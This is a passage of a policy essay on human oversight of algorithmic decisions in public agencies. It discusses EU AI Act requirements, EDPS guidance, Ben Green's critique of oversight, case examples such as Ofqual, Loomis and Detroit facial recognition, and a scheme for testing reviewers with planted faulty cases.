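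Two other changes could give supervisors information they lack. Deployers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised or artificial data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A statistician whose files do not record ethnic origin might then be able to compare ethnic groups. This part of the law allows deployers to run such checks but does not require them to.

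The Omnibus's other change clarifies how public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could use this to request a list of the system's inputs. It might recognise the interpreter variable at once, but it would need a reason to examine that particular office.

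Technical standards may settle how much a supervisor has to know. A system that conforms to an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one such standard, on quality management. The others are still in development. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. If the standards and guidelines describe oversight only in terms of screens, buttons and training certificates, the narrow reading will probably prevail.

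### Official advice on expertise

The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), gives practical advice and states that it does not interpret the law. It defines oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. By that standard, a reviewer who cannot recognise unfairness provides little effective oversight, even if she is certified.

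The paper also warns against assuming that supervisors have the independence and expertise to disagree with a system. A reviewer may defer to the system because she feels unqualified to question complex data. A social worker may know far more about an applicant's life than the system does, but she could still doubt herself if she saw only a precise-looking score and did not know which facts had gone into it. She therefore needs some technical knowledge to rely confidently on what she knows about applicants.

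Experts can also lack authority. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual but had no power to change how it used the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent. Ofqual could easily have had more expertise, but the experts would have needed freedom to speak and some influence over the result.

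The EDPS proposes presuming that a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the decisions but frequently followed the tool. Under the EDPS's proposal, the police would have to plan their oversight as if the tool decided alone. This default is sensible because it makes the organisation prove that its reviewers contribute something.

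### Green's case against relying on oversight

One of Green's two objections to the whole approach is that people cannot do what the policies demand. Reviewers follow bad advice, override good advice and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, and neither explanations nor training reliably prevents this. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. There is also reason to doubt that staff can check an algorithm's predictions, since agencies usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do.

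The other objection is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it must not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, a judge's belief that it made no difference is too weak a safeguard.

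Oversight can also shift blame onto the supervisor. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 100 matches would include 4 correct ones. A careful officer who confirmed all 4 and rejected nine out of ten of the wrong ones would still confirm 9.6 wrong matches on average, so about 71% of the confirmed matches would be wrong. The people who chose the system bear more responsibility for that result than the officer does.

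The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green acknowledges that child-protection workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and the later trials in Colorado and Northampton County found that children did better when staff could consult a score. The critique also covers only people's judgments of individual outputs. It is a strong argument against relying on case reviewers, but it does not settle what a statistician or lawyer could achieve by examining the whole system.

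Testing supervisors would not answer the objection about legitimacy, because that objection does not depend on how well reviewers perform. If an office should not be ranking people by suspicion at all, a highly competent reviewer makes the ranking harder to oppose, since the office can point to her good work.

### Justifying a system before using it

Green would therefore require a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, in which case no amount of accuracy or oversight could make it acceptable. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, predicts something the agency can measure validly, and is open to inspection.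 The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests. The two questions together suggest who should decide:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the top-left and bottom-right cases, people could use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research showed it helped them. The benefits office would probably fall in the top row, because its data do not distinguish fraud from forgotten forms. The office would have to correct its target before asking whether its reviewers were effective.

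If the agency still wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to show that the combination improved decisions. Green proposes experiments with lay people first, because they are quick and cheap, then experiments with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring after the launch. The experiments with lay people could reveal automation bias, but online volunteers are unlikely to have much relevant context, such as knowledge of discrimination law or evictions, so their failures would not show which errors a caseworker could catch.

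Finally, the agency would publish its justification and wait for democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments must report on how they plan to use it, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval. At the national level, Green suggests the American procedure in which agencies publish a draft regulation and respond to public comments.

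A published list of inputs might have exposed the Dutch nationality indicator years earlier. But the procedure relies on honest reports, and the officials behind Robodebt kept any mention of income averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet. Public approval is also weak protection for a small group that most voters dislike, so the check on fundamental rights has to come before the vote and must not depend on it.

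Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a consultation on a questionnaire to help them. Such an assessment could make an office think about evictions before launch, but a completed questionnaire would not show that the office's reviewers can recognise an unfair decision. In 2022 Green found no policy that required agencies to test how people worked with an algorithm before using it, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires such a test.

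### Testing the supervisors

Supporters of the duty of oversight can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from badly prepared reviewers, so the office should find out why they did poorly rather than drop the duty. Removing it could also leave applicants with no one to correct obvious mistakes. On this view, the law should require proof that supervisors can do the job. Green demands the same proof, and the main disagreement is about what happens without it. He would keep the system out of use, while a duty to test might let the office continue using it and try again.

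*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist takes little effort and would detect a missing stop button. But the reviewer who approved a file because she saw nothing wrong with the interpreter variable would pass the checklist, since she has a stop button, the authority to use it and a training certificate. Only a test with real or realistic cases would reveal the gap in her knowledge.

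To cover non-technical anomalies, such a test would need faults written by people outside the technical team, including lawyers, caseworkers and former applicants. Each faulty file should be paired with a similar file without a fault. For example, two applicants might both have moved four times in a year, one after a series of evictions and the other while claiming from addresses where nobody lived. A reviewer who stops both investigations has learned to distrust the address variable but not to tell when it is misleading. The files without faults would also help measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

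A test with more planted faults can also separate good reviewers from weak ones more reliably. Suppose an office wants to pass reviewers who catch 80% of faults and fail those who catch 50%. With 10 planted faults and a pass mark of 8, the weaker reviewer passes about 5% of the time and the better one about two-thirds of the time. With 30 faults and a pass mark of 20, the weaker reviewer still passes about 5% of the time, but the better one passes about 97% of the time.

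Separate results for ethical, legal and strategic faults would therefore take about 90 planted files. If only 2% of real files are faulty, a realistic test would contain 4,500 files, more than four years of flagged applications in the benefits office. The office could instead test knowledge and vigilance separately. A one-day exam with many faults would show what a reviewer recognises when she is looking for faults, and a few planted files each month would show whether the whole team stays alert in ordinary work.

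Some faults are disputed. If three discrimination lawyers disagree about whether an input is lawful, the examiners should not mark either answer wrong. They could ask the reviewer to explain the problem and decide whether it needs advice, then judge whether her reasons were sound. They should also invite objections not on their list and have independent experts assess those objections afterwards.

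The test also has to go beyond case files and include the people who oversee the whole system. The statisticians should receive a report with a hidden disparity, and whoever is responsible for legal compliance should receive a list containing an unlawful input. To test for strategic faults, a manager could receive records of a year of investigations that seemed successful but recovered less than they cost.

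Finally, the examiners should check whether the office acts on a correct answer. If a reviewer reports an unlawful input in a trial version of the system and her manager thanks her, but the input is still there three months later, the office has failed the test even though she passed.
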